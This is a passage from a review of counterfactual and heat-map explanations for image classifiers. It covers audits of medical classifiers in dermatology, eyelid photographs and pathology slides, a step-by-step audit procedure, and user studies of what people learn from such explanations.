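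This check makes the explanation plausible. But the panel might never have looked at the data if the first explanation had fit, and experts can usually think of a reason for either direction. Training a classifier only on standard X-rays would be a better test. If collarbone height still affected its predictions of race, the type of X-ray could not be the whole explanation.

### What the model uses and what reveals disease

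As with the eyeliner, making the eyelids paler in a photograph tests only the classifier. To learn whether people with high blood sugar really have paler eyelids, researchers would have to measure paleness in real photographs of patients whose blood sugar is known. To test the panel's explanation, that diabetes affects the oil glands in the eyelid, they would need a clinical study that follows patients over time. Even if both claims turned out to be true, the paleness would be an effect of the disease, not a cause.

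The accuracy of the classifier matters more for claims about disease than for claims about the model. Lang and colleagues aimed to explain classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, so that the attributes would reflect real information in the images. Four of the eight classifiers have an AUC below 0.8, although the one for haemoglobin is very close. A developer may still want to know which attributes a poor classifier responds to. But the pale eyelids, perhaps the most interesting medical hypothesis in the study, come from the least accurate classifier.

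An attribute can also predict disease in one dataset but not in others. A thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris that is common in old age, lowered the prediction of high blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suspected that the older people who remained were unusually healthy. If that is right, a classifier that relies on the ring could make errors at a hospital that also treats the sickest patients.

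### A procedure for similar audits

An auditor can combine the blinded counts of the first study with the panel of the second:

1. **Sample the images at random** from those the model will face in use. Record how many fail the screening and for what reason, since the findings apply only to the rest.
2. **Make paired counterfactuals** for each image, one on either side of the threshold, with the same settings for every model.
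3. **Hide the labels.** The experts should not know which model a pair comes from or which image has which prediction. An expert who knows that the left image is "malignant" will look for signs of cancer there.
4. **Start with free text**, then merge the answers into a list. Keep a field for new attributes.
5. **Count across images.** If experts note an attribute in 30 of 100 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%. Adding a second expert doesn't halve this uncertainty, because both look at the same images.
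6. **Predict a direction and test it** on new images, if possible with an edit that needs no generator.
7. **Ask a panel what the attribute means** only after the blinded descriptions are complete. Lang and colleagues' panel has a good scheme for this. As Lang and colleagues describe it, each attribute is either a known association, one in the literature that could merit more statistics, a new one to investigate, or a probable confounder.

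In the sixth step, the auditor needs an edit that separates the explanations they want to compare. If darkening every image raises the score, for example, the auditor can't conclude that the classifier relies on skin tone, because darkening also mimics poor lighting.

### Separating stain from tissue

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with microscope images. One of the study's classifiers predicts from a tissue slide whether a bowel tumour has high microsatellite instability, a genetic marker. Three pathologists reviewed 52 series of images, each running from an original to its counterfactual. As the prediction moved towards high instability, glands disappeared, solid growth increased and more mucus appeared, which matches what pathologists know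 about such tumours. But the colours often changed too, so the classifier may also have been using differences in how laboratories stain their slides.

The researchers used a separate stain-transfer method to build two hybrids from each pair. One combines the original tissue with the counterfactual's stain, and the other does the reverse. Suppose the logit is −4 for the original, −3 if only the stain changes, 3 if only the tissue changes, and 5 if both change. Changing the stain adds 1 before the tissue changes and 2 afterwards, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. The tissue accounts for the other 7.5 of the total increase of 9.

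Across 108 patients, counterfactuals towards high instability raised the logit by a median of 8.9. Tissue contributed a median of 7.4 and stain 1.1, and tissue contributed more in every patient. Žigutytė and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is only approximate, but it answers the kind of question that the dermatology audit had to leave open about skin tone and lighting. The classifier was moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on slides from another collection.

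Their expert review was weaker than that of DeGrave and colleagues because the original image was always on the left and the pathologists chose from a fixed checklist. In the paper's charts, a feature also counts as present if any of the three pathologists noted it. If each pathologist wrongly reports a feature 10% of the time, independently of the others, it will count as present in 27% of the images that don't have it.

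To check how realistic their generated images were, the researchers asked four raters to judge a mixture of 150 real and 150 generated images. The raters mistook 41.7% of the generated images for real ones. The edits also moved the predictions of three separately trained classifiers in the intended direction.

### Auditing classifiers with known answers

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026), Rahman, Islam and colleagues tested whether an audit can find the right answer when that answer is already known. Their diffusion model has seven adjustable settings, one for each sign on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. They raised each setting from 0 to 1 and recorded the change in a classifier's logit. They also trained control classifiers, each to detect one sign, such as irregular pigmentation, to see whether the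 audit would identify that sign.

The first attempt failed by the rule set in advance. One control was trained on images with the highest and lowest scores for a blue-white veil, but the audit found that it responded mainly to blood vessels and pigmentation. Veils were so rare that the two groups of images differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veils, compared with 1.22 in blood vessels, so the control had probably learned to detect something other than a veil.

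Rahman and colleagues then built better controls from pairs of images that differed in the target sign but were similar in the other six. The audit found the right sign for all 16 controls, which covered four signs. An older method, which looks for a concept's direction in the classifier's activations, found it for 11. The same model had labelled both these controls and the generator's training images, so both sets of labels could contain the same mistakes. With labels from a second model, the audit was right for all 12 controls it could test, but there were too few suitable images to test regression (scar-like areas in a lesion), one of the four signs.

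The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so these classifiers could learn nothing real about the disease. Eleven of them still responded more to the pigmentation knob than to any other. A classifier's strongest response being to pigmentation is therefore weak evidence that it uses pigmentation to detect melanoma. The size of the response is better evidence. Relative to the normal spread of each classifier's logits, the response averaged 1.01 for the six main melanoma classifiers and 0.23 for the shuffled ones.

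The response to pigmentation also appeared in all 15 melanoma classifiers trained on one dataset and all six trained on another, while the response to regression did not carry over to the second dataset. These results, from a different generator and different classifiers, support DeGrave and colleagues' main finding. Adding a classifier trained on shuffled labels to their audit would show how often dermatologists note darker pigment even when the classifier has learned nothing about melanoma.

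The knobs are not cleanly separated. Turning up the pigmentation knob raised a second model's veil score by 7.2 standard deviations and its pigmentation score by only 3.2. In a later analysis, the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the effect on the melanoma classifiers, but most of the variation in their responses remained unexplained. No dermatologist examined the images, which were only 128 pixels wide. The classifiers clearly respond to the knob named "pigmentation", but a dermatologist might use a different name for what it changes.

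## What people learn from these explanations

Researchers often test whether explanations look realistic or whether people can recognise what changed. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the generated retinal image out of three, and the StylEx volunteers tried to recognise an attribute they had just seen. Neither task shows whether people understood the classifier. Kelly and colleagues leave to future work whether doctors can use their images to audit a model.

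Studies of what people learn from these explanations usually measure one of four outcomes: whether people can predict the model's answer on new inputs, whether they notice when the model relies on a shortcut, whether they make better decisions, and whether they feel that they understand. An explanation can improve one of these and make another worse.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, describes a deliberately bad classifier trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever the background was snowy or light. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. They answered questions about the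 classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

Before seeing the explanations, 12 of the 27 participants named snow as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 named snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

The study had no control group. Some participants may have noticed the snow because they looked at the photographs twice, or because the repeated question suggested they had missed something. No participants saw a heat map unrelated to the classifier, so the result doesn't show how much LIME's particular map contributed.

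In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) added both controls. They recruited 1,150 people online across three tasks and assigned about 30 to each condition. During training, participants saw the model's answers with a heat map from one method, with no explanation, or with a map of eye-catching regions made without using the model. They then predicted the model's answers on new images without seeing any explanations. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three sessions. Grad-CAM uses gradients to locate the regions behind a class score.

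| Images | No explanation | Map that ignores the model | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9 | 61.4 | 78.1 | 84.1 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 82.4 |
| ImageNet, half misclassified | 58.8 | 48.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

For the wolves, heat maps clearly helped, and their content was what mattered. For the leaves, they mostly made people learn faster. Grad-CAM's lead over no explanation fell from 12 percentage points in the first session to 4 in the third. On ImageNet, where the aim was to understand the model's mistakes, neither method helped. Standard faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would be useful to people, so an auditor can't use them in place of a user study.

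### Counterfactuals or a grid of examples?

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked whether counterfactuals reveal more than ordinary images shown with the model's scores. They generated pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in leg position. In the training images, the animal's colour and block shape also correlated with the class, but the background and posture did not.

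Of 240 participants, the researchers kept 192 after excluding careless or confused answers. Each participant saw one of three displays. The first was a grid of 50 images sorted into five columns by the model's logit. The second, the counterfactual display, had rows of images that changed gradually from one class to the other. An invertible network produced these images. This kind of classifier can turn its own internal features back into an image, so it needs no separate generator. The third display highlighted image regions that matched concepts, which are patterns inside the network. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model.

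They were right 84.5% of the time with counterfactuals and 80.8% with the grid, a difference that was not statistically significant. With concepts they were right only 32% of the time, worse than guessing. The similar averages for counterfactuals and the grid hide large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Labels that flip when it changes | Intended answer | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with the grid |
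|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | Relevant | 100% | 85.9% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | 2.6% | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | about 3.5% | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% |

Counterfactuals made the colour shortcut easier to find but led more people to suspect the background. The intended answers are also debatable. Sixt and colleagues count block shape as relevant but not posture, because shape's effect had a consistent direction. Yet changing the posture flipped almost as many labels as changing the shape, so a participant who called posture relevant was not clearly wrong.

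### Accepting or rejecting the model's answer

Spotting a shortcut doesn't necessarily help someone decide whether a particular answer is right. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people an image with a ResNet-34 classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Most groups also saw one kind of explanation. The table shows each group's accuracy.

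| Additional information | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map from a search for the best mask | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three most similar training images with that label | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, a heat map that ignored the classifier was about as useful to people as maps that explained it, while seeing similar training images helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did. If the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets make the mistake obvious. A heat map often just highlights the bird, whether the label is right or wrong.

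The similar images lowered accuracy on dog breeds. Most people can't tell closely related breeds apart, so a photograph of the wrong breed seems to confirm the model's answer. Accuracy also depends on the mix of test images. Nguyen and colleagues used equal numbers of correct answers, ordinary mistakes and adversarial examples, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the model's answer, which lowers accuracy when most answers are wrong.

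When the researchers left out adversarial examples and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the dataset, people shown similar images had the best result for dogs, at 82.9%. Automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold scored 81.1%, and people shown heat maps scored lower still.

In a smaller test on ImageNet, six machine learning researchers shown similar images were right 76.7% of the time, and five shown Grad-CAM explanations were right 68.0% of the time. The difference is in the same direction as in the main study, but the groups were too small to establish its size.

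### Exploring a model through a latent space

People can generate their own explanations instead of looking at finished ones. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026), a study from Hasselt University, presents a tool for this called LAPEX. It shows training images as points on a two-dimensional map of a VAE's latent space. Users can pick a location to see the image the VAE generates there and the classifier's output for it. They can also use a slider to morph one image into another.

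Sixteen computer scientists used both LAPEX and a static map made with t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar data points close together but cannot generate images for the gaps between them. Each participant used one tool with handwritten digits and the other with small pictures of clothing, and the researchers balanced the order. Participants scored an average of 90% with LAPEX and 63% with the static map on questions about what would have to change for an image to get another label.

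The 95% confidence interval for this gain is 4 to 52 percentage points, and Vanbrabant and colleagues describe the comparison as underpowered. The task also suits the tool, since the slider shows the change directly. The study found no significant gain in locating decision boundaries or in ranking classes by similarity. People who used LAPEX first and then the static map were more confident about boundaries with the static map, whose clusters look more clearly separated.

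The final task showed that LAPEX can lead people to trust a classifier too much. Participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they would trust the classifier there. One region contained no real data, but the classifier gave confident answers for the images that LAPEX generated in it. Nine of the 16 participants ranked this region higher with LAPEX than with the static map, in some cases above a region of real images from a single class. They took the classifier's confidence on the generated images as evidence that it was reliable there.

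### How many edits people and networks need

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgement with that of classifiers. For a street scene that the classifier labels "stop", the method finds a similar scene labelled "move" and lists the objects to add, remove or replace. An image generator makes these edits one at a time until the classifier's label changes. Thirty-one participants marked the step in the sequences at which they thought the label should change.

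| Classifier | Edits until its label changed | Edits until people would change it | Images people judged free of severe defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 60% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70% |

In one scene, removing the car ahead was enough to change the answer from "stop" for the participants and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DenseNet's label stayed "stop" until the sixth edit, by which time the pavement on one side and a building on the other had also been removed. A reader who saw only the first and last images would probably attribute the change to the missing car, but the full sequence shows that removing the car alone did not change DenseNet's label.

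Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models use concepts more like people's than the conventional image classifiers do. The size of the gap supports this, but its direction is weak evidence, because each sequence stopped when the classifier's label changed. People could choose an earlier step or none, but not a later one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped to order and place the edits, which may have favoured the Claude classifiers. Defects build up with every edit, so image damage may have caused some of DenseNet's late changes. The researchers call the human results early insights from a modest sample.

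### What doctors feel and what they do

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, which had a median of only ten participants. Twenty-five of the 33 studies that directly measured understanding, usually by ratings, reported an improvement, as did 23 of the 34 that measured decisions. Only six directly tested whether explanations protect doctors from a wrong AI answer, and two of those found a benefit.

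The larger studies show why ratings are not enough:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heat map accompanied it. The last step was not significant, and 31% of the decisions that people changed because of the heat map were changes for the worse.
- Twenty-eight clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as the explanations grew more detailed, while their trust stayed the same.
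- Twenty-seven ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six types of explanation.

Only five of the 51 studies tested counterfactuals. The strongest of these, the GANterfactual trial, randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or another heat-map method. People shown counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so the trial doesn't show that counterfactuals improve diagnosis.

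A newer study did involve medical staff, but it didn't ask them to explain a classifier. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (Mohr, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 26 medical students and 16 doctors saw a real X-ray and two generated versions of the same patient with other conditions. They moved a slider towards the version that showed a named condition, such as pneumonia. They scored 67 out of 100 on average, and leaving the slider in the middle would have scored 50. In a separate diagnosis task, participants' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. No group trained without counterfactuals, so the study can't show that the images improved learning.

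### Three ways to misread a counterfactual

Readers tend to judge an attribute's importance by how visibly it changes. In Sixt and colleagues' counterfactuals, the background shifted by only 0.045 on average, compared with 0.66 for leg position. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the background shift, 12 called the background relevant because it changed, and 9 called it irrelevant because it changed so little. Neither argument is sound, because the size of a visible change doesn't show how strongly the classifier responds to it.

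Readers may also mistake an image that explains the classifier for information about the patient. Mohr and colleagues' X-rays, which are meant to show how the patient's lungs would look with another disease, can look similar to images made to explain a pneumonia classifier. The studies above did not measure how often readers confuse the two, but the risk is clear when both carry a caption such as "the same patient without pneumonia".

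The third mistake is to expect a rule without exceptions. One of Sixt and colleagues' participants dismissed colour, reasoning that "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour shortcut, which affected the label mainly when the leg position was ambiguous. Changing the colour flipped about 7 labels in 100, so someone who saw only one of those seven images could make the opposite mistake and conclude that colour usually decides the label.

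### What helps

People generalise better from explanations of varied examples. LIME's developers showed online workers explanations of two text classifiers and asked which would work better on new websites. The worse classifier had scored higher on the original test data (94.0% to 88.6%) but scored lower on the websites (57.3% to 69.0%). Most participants chose correctly, and they did better when an algorithm picked six messages whose explanations covered many different influential words than when it picked six at random. In a second experiment, where varied examples again worked better, people without machine learning training improved the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. This took them about 11 minutes over three rounds.

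Real images are a useful check on generated ones. Sixt and colleagues' grid was better for ruling out the background, and their counterfactuals were better for finding the colour shortcut. It therefore makes sense to show both, although no participant saw them together. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend clearly marking generated images and showing how far they are from the nearest real example, but they have not yet tested whether this prevents misplaced trust.

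Having readers compare alternatives before they accept an answer may also help. Ud Din and colleagues describe two small studies, with 10 and 16 participants, in which doctors saw arguments for and against a diagnosis or saw similar past cases. Both studies reported better accuracy, and in the second it rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The blinded dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' study also had to compare images.

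Studies of counterfactuals seem to contradict each other mainly because they compare them with different kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals beat two kinds of heat map in the GANterfactual trial, but roughly tied with a well-designed grid of examples in Sixt and colleagues' study. Both results can hold if example images help people more than heat maps do, as Nguyen and colleagues found on ImageNet. A trial in which doctors decide whether to accept an AI's diagnosis, using either counterfactuals or similar real cases, would be more informative than another comparison with heat maps.

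These tests don't have to be expensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one method on one task at $50, and Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one explanation with their grid would cost about £1,400. Doctors' time would cost more, but an auditor can first use lay participants to find out whether a display misleads people about a model whose shortcut is already known.
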